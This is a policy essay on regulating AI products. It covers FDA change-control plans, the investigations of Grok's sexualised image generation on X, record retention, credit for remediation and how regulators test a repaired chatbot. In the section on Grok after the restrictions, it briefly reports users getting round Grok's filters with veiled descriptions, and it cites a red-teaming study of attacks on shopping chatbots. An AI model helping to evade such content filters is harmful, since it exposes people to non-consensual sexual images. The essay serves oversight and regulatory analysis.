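A study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 90% of the PCCPs included a list of changes and 72% had all four elements that the researchers looked for. One of these elements was a plan for telling users about changes. Of the PCCPs that included such a plan, 70% relied on labels or instructions and only 18% on release notes.

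*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) counted 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, the other two years would account for only 15 plans among more than 600 devices. The teams probably counted differently, but by either count most devices had no plan. Neither study measured whether devices with plans are safer or whether their makers keep better records of old versions.

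Chatbots are harder to regulate than scan readers because nobody can list everything a user might ask. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, asking for advice on how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments with competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Would the same rules suit consumer software?

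One objection is that the FDA's rules suit products that change slowly and need a licence. ChatGPT changed at least nine times in two months early in 2026. Almarie and colleagues found that the most common kind of FDA review took a median of 151 days for AI devices. A review of that length for the first change would still have been under way when the ninth was made. Companies would probably update less often, and safety fixes would be delayed along with other changes.

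Business groups make a version of this argument even about medical products. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. But the Chamber supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. By that standard, a chatbot that tells customers which medicines they can combine deserves stricter rules than one that suggests recipes.

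The objection is strong against review before release but much weaker against keeping evidence. A drug company has to store samples of every batch in suitable conditions, while a chatbot company needs to store only one copy of each version. Suppose it released 50 versions a year, each with entirely new weights filling a terabyte, and kept each for three years. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a year's versions would cost $36,000. The real figure would often be lower, since many updates change only a prompt or a setting. Keeping the old versions working would cost more, because engineers would also have to preserve the software and sometimes the hardware that ran them.

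Vague rules can make record keeping expensive. FDA guidance on the scope of Part 11 describes complaints that broad readings of the rules had raised costs far beyond what anyone expected and discouraged new technology, without much benefit to public health. Audit trails and record retention were among the main complaints, and the agency responded by interpreting Part 11 more narrowly. A rule for chatbots could avoid some of that trouble by applying only to uses where a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone, and by naming the few things a company must keep, such as the version log and a snapshot of each release.

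The drug rules are hardest to copy for AI when a company rents its model. A tablet maker can take a sample from every shipment of an ingredient it buys, but a pharmacy chain that rents a model never receives the weights, so the duty to keep them would have to fall on the developer.

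## The investigations of Grok on X

Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, changed at least twice in January 2026 while British and European regulators were deciding whether to investigate it. Users had found that it would undress people in ordinary photographs and post the results publicly. Ofcom opened its investigation between the two changes, and the European Commission opened its own after both. By early December 2026, neither had announced a finding on whether X broke the law over Grok.

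### Changes to Grok and steps by the regulators

The Commission had been investigating X under the Digital Services Act since December 2023, partly over its recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. In September 2025 the Commission also asked X about Grok, including antisemitic posts the chatbot had made that summer, according to IT-Online.

On 29 December, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, The Independent reported. Two days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting British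 users.

| Date | Change to Grok or X | Step by a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | | The Commission's first retention order takes effect |
| 29 December 2025 | Image editing with one click | |
| 31 December 2025 | | The first retention order reaches its end date |
| 5 January 2026 | | Ofcom demands an explanation |
| 8 January | Only paying users can create images through Grok on X | The Commission orders X to keep all Grok documents |
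| 12 January | | Ofcom opens its investigation |
| 14 January | New limits on undressing real people | |
| 15 January | | Ofcom welcomes the limits and continues |
| 26 January | | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| By 14 October | X closes a gap in its age checks | Ofcom sets aside its inquiry into the duties to protect children |

The Independent gives 9 January as the date of the restriction to paying users, perhaps because of the time difference. Grok was posting almost half a million images a day, so an investigator would need the exact minute of the change from X's version log to match each image to the right version.

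The unrestricted feature stayed online for about three more days after Ofcom contacted X. Ofcom does not appear to have published any test from that time. Its main evidence about that version will have to come from X's records and from images that outsiders collected.

### Two retention orders and a possible gap

In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms. The order was to run from 17 January to 31 December 2025, unless the investigation ended sooner, according to EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X*.

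On 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying this meant "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them". He described the order as an extension of the 2025 order on X's "algorithms and recommender systems", according to LexisNexis.

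The new order was much broader than the old one. The word "data" also makes it harder for X to argue that the order left out the model, filters or output logs.

But the Commission announced the extension eight days after the first order's end date. The published accounts mention no order in force from 1 to 7 January, when the flood of images was near its peak. The first order also did not clearly cover the image editor, which is not a recommender system. X could therefore have deleted the plans, test results and messages behind the December launch without breaching the published terms of either order, though there is no public evidence that it did. The Commission could have avoided this doubt by naming Grok in a retention order in September, when it sent its questions.

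### How outsiders counted the images

Grok's account on X posts its images publicly, so outsiders could count them without the company's help. The best-known estimate is in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The British nonprofit randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had produced on X over 11 days, from 29 December to 8 January according to Conger and colleagues. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January as the end, but 11 full days from 29 December end on the 8th.

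An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the sample, and the researchers checked every image of a child by hand, Red Hot Cyber reports. They counted 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They then scaled up these shares:

- 12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images
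- 101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

The sampling error in the first figure is only about 30,000 either way. The second is based on 101 images, so the true number could plausibly be from 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes by the sorting model matter more for the larger figure. The model had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines the share of flagged images that were actually sexualised with the share of all sexualised images that the model flagged. If those shares were 91% and 99%, the score would still be about 95%, but the true total would be closer to 2.8 million than 3 million.

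Two other teams counted different things:

| Study | Period | Images examined | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% sexualised, and 0.5% sexualised images of children |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

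*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports the third study, by the research group AI Forensics. Its sample starts four days before the editing feature launched, so it mixes images from two versions of the product. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). The 2% figure includes people who looked exactly 18 and images that were not sexual, so it does not contradict the Center's 0.5%.

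The totals also help separate the effect of the feature from that of Musk's post. If the counts by the Center and by Conger and colleagues are comparable, Grok posted a total of between 100,000 and 220,000 images on 29 and 30 December. After Musk's post, it averaged almost 500,000 a day. Publicity must therefore explain much of the increase.

#### What the estimate can prove in law

The Center's categories do not match any criminal offence. It counted a person in swimwear as sexualised, but such a picture may not be an "intimate image" under British law. Sharing an intimate image of an adult is illegal only without that person's consent. The Independent reports that the Center could not tell whether the people shown had consented, because it had neither the prompts nor the original pictures. Some images might show people who had asked Grok to alter their own photos.

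Consent is no defence for sexual images of children, but some of the 101 images may show only swimwear. Ofcom (2026) explains in an update on the case that British law bans possession of images of under-18s that are intimate or depict sexual activity, even if they are computer-generated. Someone would have to judge each image against that definition.

The estimate also covers the whole world, while Ofcom and the Commission must consider the risk to people in the UK and the EU, respectively. X's duties concern how it assessed and reduced risks, so even thousands of illegal images would not automatically prove a breach, though X would have trouble arguing that its precautions had been adequate.

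The estimate is more useful as evidence of what X could have discovered before the launch. If 65% of images were sexualised, staff who tried just ten requests typical of those 11 days would almost certainly have seen one. They would have needed to try about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing a sexualised image of a child. Requests such as "put her in a bikini" were easy to anticipate, although X can fairly reply that nobody knew in December what users would ask for in January.

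### What Grok did after the restrictions

Limiting image creation to paying users greatly reduced the number of images. However, several outlets found similar functions still available elsewhere, including on Grok's own website, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*.

X then announced further restrictions, saying it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing "such as bikinis". About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but did put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. A regulator that tested only the word "bikini" on X would have greatly overestimated how much X had fixed.

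The difference between X and the app also matters legally, because Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if they are pornographic, come from an internet search or can be shared with other users of the service. X restricted Grok on its own platform, which Ofcom could investigate, but not in the app, which was mostly outside Ofcom's powers. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation on 3 February that covers both X and xAI, including the safeguards they used when developing Grok.

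In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of women that people had made with xAI's image tool, some of them photorealistic. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users were getting round the restrictions with veiled descriptions, and that some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) emphasises that Grok was still hosting such images. Hosting an old image and making a new one are separate failures, and an investigator would need each image's creation date to tell which had occurred. An image made in early January and still online in June would point to poor removal, while one made in May would show that the filters had let it through.

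Canada's privacy commissioner reached preliminary findings around the same time. According to InternetUA, the commissioner said that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in proper safeguards from the start, and that there was no evidence yet that the new restrictions worked. This leaves xAI to prove that the restrictions work, but it is not a finding that they failed.

Later reports suggest that the restrictions had some effect. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak* reported in September that X had reined in Grok, but that child abuse material was still on the platform. That material is a separate problem because it concerns what users post, whichever tool they used to make it.

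These checks show that the restrictions were incomplete, but cannot show how much the restrictions reduced the harm. Another random sample of 20,000 images, taken from February and sorted in the same way, would have allowed a direct comparison with the Center's 65%, but nobody appears to have published one.

The restrictions have not stopped new cases over the earlier conduct either. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026, ten months after X tightened the restrictions. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and deliberately giving Grok weaker safeguards to attract users.

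### Ofcom narrows its case

Ofcom began by investigating whether X had met its duties on both illegal content and the protection of children. It has since found a flaw in X's age checks, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October. Accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes see pornography that the checks should have hidden. Ofcom said the flaw occurred only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation.

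X changed the checks immediately after Ofcom raised its concerns. Ofcom then decided not to take forward, "at this time", its assessment of X's duties to assess risks to children, keep children safe, and handle reports and complaints about content harmful to children. It made no findings on these duties and may return to them if new information comes to light. It is continuing to assess X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material.

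Ofcom has therefore neither found X in breach of its duties to children nor cleared it. The repair that led Ofcom to narrow its case was separate from the January restrictions on Grok, which did not lead it to drop any part of the case. Ofcom did not publish how long the gap had existed, how many children could have used it, or how it had verified the repair. If Ofcom reopens this part of the case, it will need evidence of how the old checks worked.

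On 2 December, Ofcom's case page still listed the investigation as open, with no provisional notice of contravention. In that notice, Ofcom would set out its view and evidence for X to answer. Ofcom had promised another update before the end of the year.

### What each authority still needs to prove

| Remaining question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Ofcom: did X update its risk assessment before making a significant change? | The assessment with a reliable date, the launch plan and the record of who approved it |
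| Ofcom: did X take proportionate steps to keep illegal images from British users? | The filters and prompts in force each day, test results, and logs of the images and who saw them |
| Ofcom: did X remove illegal images quickly once it knew of them? | The time of each report and removal |
| Commission: did X assess and reduce the risks that Grok created in the EU? | Its risk reports, internal tests and records of its safety measures |
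| Commission: did X send a special risk report before adding Grok features that critically affected its risks? | The Commission's own files and the launch date of each feature in the EU |

The first question depends on whether one-click editing was a significant change, and on what X had assessed before launching it on 29 December. X might argue that the change was minor because Grok could already make images. Ofcom could point to the huge increase in images after the launch, but its case would be stronger if it had a message from December in which staff predicted that increase or warned of abuse. Ofcom sent X binding demands for information in the week after it opened the investigation.

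Re-running the December version would help less here than in the pharmacy case. Staff could learn whether the old filters blocked a request, but if they let the model finish an illegal picture of a child, they would possess banned material. They would need legal authority and strict controls, or a test that stops once the filter has blocked or allowed the request. Using existing logs would avoid generating new images, but whoever handles the logs would still need legal authority.

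The Center found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, according to SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. That is about 29 images. The duty to remove an image swiftly depends on when X learned of it, so Ofcom needs the reports users sent. An image X had known about for ten days would be much stronger evidence than one nobody had reported.

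The question about the special report should be the easiest for the Commission to answer. The Digital Services Act required X to send the report to the Commission before deployment, so the Commission must already know whether it received one. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) confirms that it is examining whether X met this duty. Proving that the features had a "critical impact" on X's risks is harder, and X could dispute this for the December editor as well as for earlier versions of Grok.

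The Commission also has public evidence that no software update can change. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports neither mentioned Grok nor assessed it as a risk. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess. X could reply that Grok is a separate service and did not belong in the reports. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, the omission will be strong evidence of a breach, although the Commission will still need internal records to judge what X did to reduce the risks.

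X's repairs can still affect what the authorities do next. The Commission said in January that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments" to X, so the restrictions weakened the case for such measures. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service only in serious cases of continuing non-compliance, but it can fine a company for what it did before a repair. Neither authority can apply new rules to old conduct. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect only in the first week of December 2026, and Britain did not make it illegal to create or request such images of adults until 6 February.

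X and the Commission have settled other matters, but the plan in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) does not resolve the case about Grok. That plan followed a fine of €120 million over transparency and researchers' access to data. Better access could help researchers measure the effect of the next restrictions on Grok.

The order to keep Grok's records ends on 31 December 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have announced an extension by 5 December. If it again waits until the second week of January, X could delete records in the meantime without breaching the order. The American lawsuits should require the company to keep records relevant to them, but those records may not include everything the Commission needs, such as X's work on European risk reports.

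## Credit for fixing the product

After X closed a gap in its age checks, Ofcom set aside part of its case. Companies often hope for such **remediation credit**, meaning a lower penalty, a narrower case or no case at all in return for fixing the problem. They may also fear that a court will treat the fix as an admission of wrongdoing. Separate rules govern how a fix affects proof of a violation, the penalty and whether the case continues, so a fix that lowers a fine may not help end the case.

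### A later fix as evidence of fault

The pharmacy chain's lawyers might hesitate over the day 5 filter, because installing it could look like an admission that the chatbot had needed one. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence removes much of that worry. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, if a measure would have made an earlier injury less likely, nobody can use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. In a note quoted in Crushendo's *FRE 407*, the rule's drafters explained that a repair is not really an admission, since a company may also make one after a pure accident, and that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

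A judge can admit the fix for other purposes. If the chain claims that no filter could have caught the question, the customer can point to the one its engineers installed four days later. If the chain claims that only the developer controlled the chatbot's answers, she can use the filter to prove that the chain also controlled them. The chain can prevent either use by conceding the point at issue, because the rule allows them only if feasibility or control is disputed. She can also use the fix to contradict a witness, but judges usually read that exception narrowly because otherwise she could bring in the filter whenever a witness called the chatbot safe.

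The rule protects less when a product changes often, because it covers only changes made after the injury. Suppose a second customer asks a reworded question on day 6, the filter misses it, and she falls ill. She can use the filter to prove that the chain already knew of the danger, because the filter came before her injury. The first customer can compare prompt 12 with prompt 11, because prompt 11 came before her injury. The first customer may also be able to use the developer's new model of day 40 if she sues only the chain, since many federal courts do not apply the rule to changes made by someone who is not a defendant.

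Rule 407 also limits only what she can use as proof in court, so the chain must still hand over relevant records about the filter before the trial. Many courts treat an investigation into the cause of an accident as separate from the repair, so an engineer's report of day 4 might reach the jury even if the filter did not. The rule does not protect a snapshot of the old version, because the snapshot is direct evidence of what the chatbot did.

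If the FTC sought an injunction, the chain itself would want the filter in evidence, to argue that the violation had ended.

### What a fix takes off a fine

Regulators can usually count a fix in the company's favour when they set a fine. The table compares the relevant factors in Article 99 of the EU AI Act, Article 83 of the GDPR and Ofcom's *Penalty guidelines*.

| | EU AI Act | GDPR | Ofcom |
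|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the breach | Cooperation with the authority to remedy it | Cooperation with the authority to remedy it | Timely and effective steps once the company knew |
| Helping the people affected | Action to reduce their harm | Action to reduce their damage | Steps to remedy the consequences |
| Coming forward | Whether the company reported the breach | Whether the company reported the breach | Cooperation with the investigation |
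| Earlier breaches | No separate entry, but other aggravating factors count | Relevant earlier infringements | May significantly increase the penalty |

These factors have no set percentages, so a company can't calculate in advance how much credit a repair will earn. They also don't explicitly include keeping the old version.

The Online Safety Act required some pornography sites to check users' ages from January 2025 and others from 25 July. Ofcom closed one case because the provider had taken steps in good faith by the deadline, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Trendio Ltd's compliance*. It also closed its case against Score Internet Group, which had missed the deadline but added checks in response to the investigation. According to National Law Review, this suggests that providers that act quickly and communicate may receive leniency.

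Other providers added checks and were still fined. Youngtek Solutions had them on all four of its sites within 12 days of the start of the investigation. Ofcom counted this as mitigating but fined the company £500,000 for the breach (*Confirmation Decision*, 2026). It gave similar credit to Fapello in another *Confirmation Decision*. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Kick Online added checks only after Ofcom's provisional decision.

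| Provider | When it added age checks | Fine for the missing checks |
|---|---|---|
| Score Internet Group | After the investigation began | None |
| Youngtek Solutions | By 22 September 2025, after the investigation began | £500,000 |
| Fapello | 27 November 2025, after the investigation began | £600,000 |
| Kick Online | After the provisional decision | £800,000 |

The length of the delay does not fully explain the fines. Score Internet Group missed its deadline by about four months and paid nothing, while Youngtek was about two months late and paid £500,000. The sites also had different audiences, and Ofcom lowered Youngtek's proposed fine after seeing its revenue figures. Fapello refused to give Ofcom some of the information it demanded, which counted against it. Ofcom did not state in either published decision how much the fix itself reduced the fine.

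In these cases a repair could do little to weaken the evidence. A missing age check is visible to anyone who opens the site, and Ofcom had taken screenshots of Youngtek's sites on several days before and after the checks appeared. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer 3% of the time, however, might pass 20 attempts in a row, so an investigator who starts late may never see the fault. Waiting for the company to finish a repair is therefore riskier for an authority when the product uses AI.

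### A fine for one company and a closed case for another

On 4 September 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced fines totalling £730,000 against the provider of the pornography site Xgroovy. The provider had introduced age checks by then, but £700,000 of the total was for not having them earlier. The other £30,000 was for failing to answer a binding demand for information. Ofcom had opened the case almost a year before, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Xgroovy[dot]com's compliance* (2025).

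The same day, Ofcom published a much gentler outcome for Mega, which runs the file-sharing service Transfer.it. Ofcom had doubted whether Mega properly assessed the risk that people would share child abuse images, and whether it compared uploads with a list of known images. Ofcom offered Mega a period of "compliance remediation" instead of opening an investigation. Mega revised its risk assessment and confirmed that image matching was fully in place. *Mega's compliance assurances in respect of Transfer.it* (Ofcom, 2026) says the regulator will take no further action for now but will keep monitoring the service. The process took about four months.

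Ofcom cited Mega's constructive attitude as one reason for taking no further action, while Xgroovy's provider had ignored a demand for information. The repairs therefore don't fully explain the different outcomes. Ofcom found that Xgroovy had broken the law, but nobody has ruled on whether Mega did, so any Transfer.it users harmed before the repair have no finding to rely on. Ofcom also took no further action against two other file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, after they introduced image matching.

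### Texas's cure period and the EU's binding commitments

In Texas, a company can use a fix to stop the state from suing. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), the attorney general must first tell the company in writing which provisions it has allegedly broken, then wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time and states in writing that it has:

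- cured the alleged violation
- provided documents showing how
- changed its internal policies as necessary to reasonably prevent further violations

The Act mostly bans deliberate misconduct, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide, so an honest mistake about two medicines would probably not break it. But it also requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their services. Suppose the chain's pharmacists had used the chatbot to advise thousands of patients without saying so. The chain could add a notice 50 days after the attorney general's letter, send a screenshot and a new staff policy, and pay no penalty. The patients could not sue under the Act, because only the state can enforce it.

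The documents must show how the company cured the violation. The Act does not expressly require test results, a copy of the old version or the attorney general's approval of the fix. It also does not define "cure". Violations that a court considers "uncurable" carry much higher penalties, of $80,000 to $200,000 each. The attorney general could argue that no update can cure an injury that has already happened. Another provision protects a company from liability if it discovers a violation through its own testing or through feedback. Read literally, this defence does not require the company to fix what it found.

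The EU's Digital Services Act gives the regulator more control. Under Article 71, a very large platform can offer commitments after the European Commission has opened formal proceedings. If the Commission thinks they will ensure compliance, it can make them legally binding and close the case. It accepted the first such commitments in August 2024, from TikTok, which promised to withdraw a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos and not to launch another that would get round the promise. A similar ban on workarounds would suit an AI product, because a company could otherwise remove a filter and introduce the same fault under another name.

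| | Texas cure | EU binding commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within 60 days of written notice | After formal proceedings open |
| Does the authority have to accept the fix? | The Act sets no approval step | Yes |
| If the company breaks its word | $10,000 to $12,000 for each breach of its statement, and daily penalties if a violation continues | The Commission can reopen the case and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
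| Finding on the earlier conduct | None | None required |

The Commission can also reopen a case if the facts change materially or if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The last ground could matter a great deal for a chatbot, because a company might sincerely promise to keep a filter while hiding test results that showed how easily users could get round it.

### When a discount makes a breach pay

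The main argument for credit is that harm stops sooner. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has 120 conversations a day about two medicines and gives dangerous advice in 3% of them. If the prospect of a lower fine persuades the chain to install the filter on day 5 instead of day 60, customers will receive about 200 fewer dangerous answers. Credit can also persuade companies to report faults that nobody outside would have discovered, and it leaves investigators more time for companies that refuse to change.

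Fines can also lead companies to fix their products. Ofcom's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025) notes that the pornography company AVS introduced new age checks on all its sites under investigation after Ofcom fined it. If companies can count on credit for later fixes, some may break the law until they are caught. Closing a case after a fix also sets no precedent. Similarly, Stability's block on certain prompts left the question of copied pictures undecided in Getty's case.

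Whether a company profits by waiting until it is caught to fix its product depends on what it earns from the breach, its chance of being caught and the size of the fine. Suppose a company can earn £30 million by breaking a rule for 30 days, with a 50% chance of being caught and fined £100 million. The expected fine is £50 million, so the breach loses £20 million on average. If the regulator halves the fine for companies that fix the product once caught, the expected fine falls to £25 million, and the breach earns £5 million on average.

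The breach pays whenever

gain > chance of being caught × fine × (1 − discount)

With these figures, any discount above 40% makes the breach profitable. But the effect depends heavily on what the company must do to earn it:

| Rule | Expected cost | Average result of the planned breach |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | £50 million | £20 million loss |
| 50% off for a fix after the company is caught | £25 million | £5 million gain |
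| 60% off, but only if the company reports itself first | £40 million | £10 million loss |
| 50% off after the company is caught, but it must also repay the £30 million | £40 million | £10 million loss |
| A free cure after notice, as in Texas | Nothing | £30 million gain |

The 60% discount is larger than the one that made the breach profitable, but it does not reward a planned breach, because a company that reports itself is certain to pay £40 million. It also gives a company that discovers a breach by accident a reason to report it, since staying silent would cost £50 million on average. In this example, any self-reporting discount between 50% and 70% would do both. A regulator should therefore give much more credit to a company that reports a fault than to one that repairs it after receiving a letter.

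In the Youngtek and Fapello decisions, Ofcom said that a penalty should "at least remove any financial benefit" of breaking the law. That minimum is too low when companies often escape being caught. If a company gained £30 million and had a 50% chance of being caught, the expected value of a £30 million fine would be only £15 million. Ofcom also wants breaking the law to be less profitable than obeying it, which requires a larger fine.

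The example assumes that managers plan the breach and know the odds. The engineers who wrote prompt 12 were trying to shorten answers and had not noticed the danger, so no fine would have deterred them. For accidents like that, the size of the discount mainly affects how quickly the company looks for faults and repairs them.

The example also leaves out compensation, legal costs and damage to the company's reputation, which make a breach less attractive. Customers won during the breach may stay for years, which makes breaching more attractive. A longer breach usually brings a larger fine, and a legal limit may prevent the regulator from raising the fine to offset a discount. Above all, the calculation includes only the company's money. If a fault could kill people, a regulator might reasonably accept a somewhat weaker deterrent to get the fault repaired on the first day.

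### How to check that the fix works

A company's claim to have fixed something is weak evidence that it has. Youngtek told Ofcom that it had removed a post advising users to get around its age checks with a VPN, software that can hide a user's location. Ofcom looked again on 6 March 2026, found the post still there and treated this as an aggravating factor. Ofcom also found a fault in the age checks on two of the sites, months after Youngtek had introduced the checks. Youngtek fixed the fault the same day.

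To judge a repaired chatbot, a regulator needs the old version as a baseline. Without it, a low rate of dangerous answers might only mean that the test questions were easy. The regulator should put the same questions to both versions under the same conditions, as in this invented test of the pharmacy's filter:

| Test | Old version | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The wording in the complaint, 1,000 times | 30 dangerous answers | 0 |
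| 3,000 unseen questions about other dangerous combinations | 90 dangerous answers | 6 |
| 1,000 questions about safe combinations | 20 refusals | 310 refusals |
| 1,000 questions about stopping a medicine | 5 dangerous answers | 25 |

Testing only the complaint's wording would suggest that the product was completely fixed. The unseen questions show a large improvement, but at 120 conversations a day, a customer would still receive a dangerous answer about every four days. The regulator should keep these questions secret until the test and write new ones for the next round.

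The last two rows show **new failures**. The filter now refuses almost a third of harmless questions, so some customers may turn to a worse source or guess. Dangerous advice about stopping a medicine has become five times as common, perhaps because the standard reply to blocked questions is badly written. If the two versions were equally dangerous on this subject, chance would produce a split as uneven as 5 and 25 only about once in 3,000 tests. The chain deserves some credit for this filter, but the regulator should not close the case yet.

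The testers and their tools can change the result as much as the fix does. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for faults in shopping chatbots with and without help from AI. On average, 4.0% of their attacks succeeded without help and 14.2% with it. A regulator that tested the old version by hand and the new one with AI could find more than three times as many faults in a product that had not changed. The researchers also interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to know which kinds of fault a test had covered and whether successful attacks still worked after a repair. Four people are too few to represent the profession, but a regulator needs the same information.

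Monitoring has to continue through later updates because they could undo a fix. For a similar reason, the FDA may refuse to close a case over a website correction that the company could easily reverse. The chain could report each month how many conversations mentioned two medicines, how many the filter blocked, and how many dangerous answers a random check found. A sudden fall in blocked questions might mean the model had improved or the filter had stopped working. The chain's engineers could find out which by sending the filter a few questions it should block.

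The chain should also have to give the regulator **notice before reversing a fix**. An engineer can switch off a filter in seconds, and the developer can unintentionally affect the filter by replacing the model behind it. As a condition of credit, the chain could agree to give 14 days' notice, with fresh test results, before removing or loosening the filter or changing models. It would need a contract requiring the developer to notify it early enough to meet that deadline. For an urgent security repair, the chain could make the change first and report it the same day.

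### Credit only for companies that keep the old version

A regulator could refuse credit for a repair unless the company saved a snapshot of the product first. Otherwise a company that overwrites the old version may benefit both from destroying evidence of the breach and from a lower penalty for the repair. Saving a copy seldom delays a repair by more than an hour, so a company that intends to cooperate can easily meet this condition.

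However, the condition might not be enough on its own. Suppose the regulator in the example is certain to prove the breach if it has the old version, but has only a 40% chance without it. If the company keeps the old version and gets 50% off, its expected fine is £25 million. If it overwrites the old version and gives up the discount, its expected fine is 50% × 40% × £100 million, or £20 million, so it does better by destroying the evidence.

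A larger discount would change that, but it would also make the original breach more profitable. It would be better to make destroying the old version costly. If the company overwrote that version after learning of the complaint, the law could presume that the version had the alleged fault until the company proved otherwise, much as the EU's Product Liability Directive presumes a product defective when a company withholds evidence. The expected fine would then rise from £20 million to as much as £50 million.

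Private lawsuits are a harder problem. Rule 407 bars the customer's lawyers from using the repair to prove the chain's fault, but they can demand the snapshot and use it to prove that the chatbot was dangerous. The chain might therefore save £5 million on a fine and owe far more in compensation. Keeping the snapshot from the customer would make credit more attractive, but regulators should not offer that because it would deny evidence to the person who was harmed. They can instead remind companies that a snapshot may also clear them.

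The condition also has to allow for limits on what a company can save. The pharmacy chain should qualify if it saved everything under its control and promptly asked the developer in writing to keep the model. If saving a copy would have delayed an urgent repair, switching the chatbot off while the copy was made should count as a fix.
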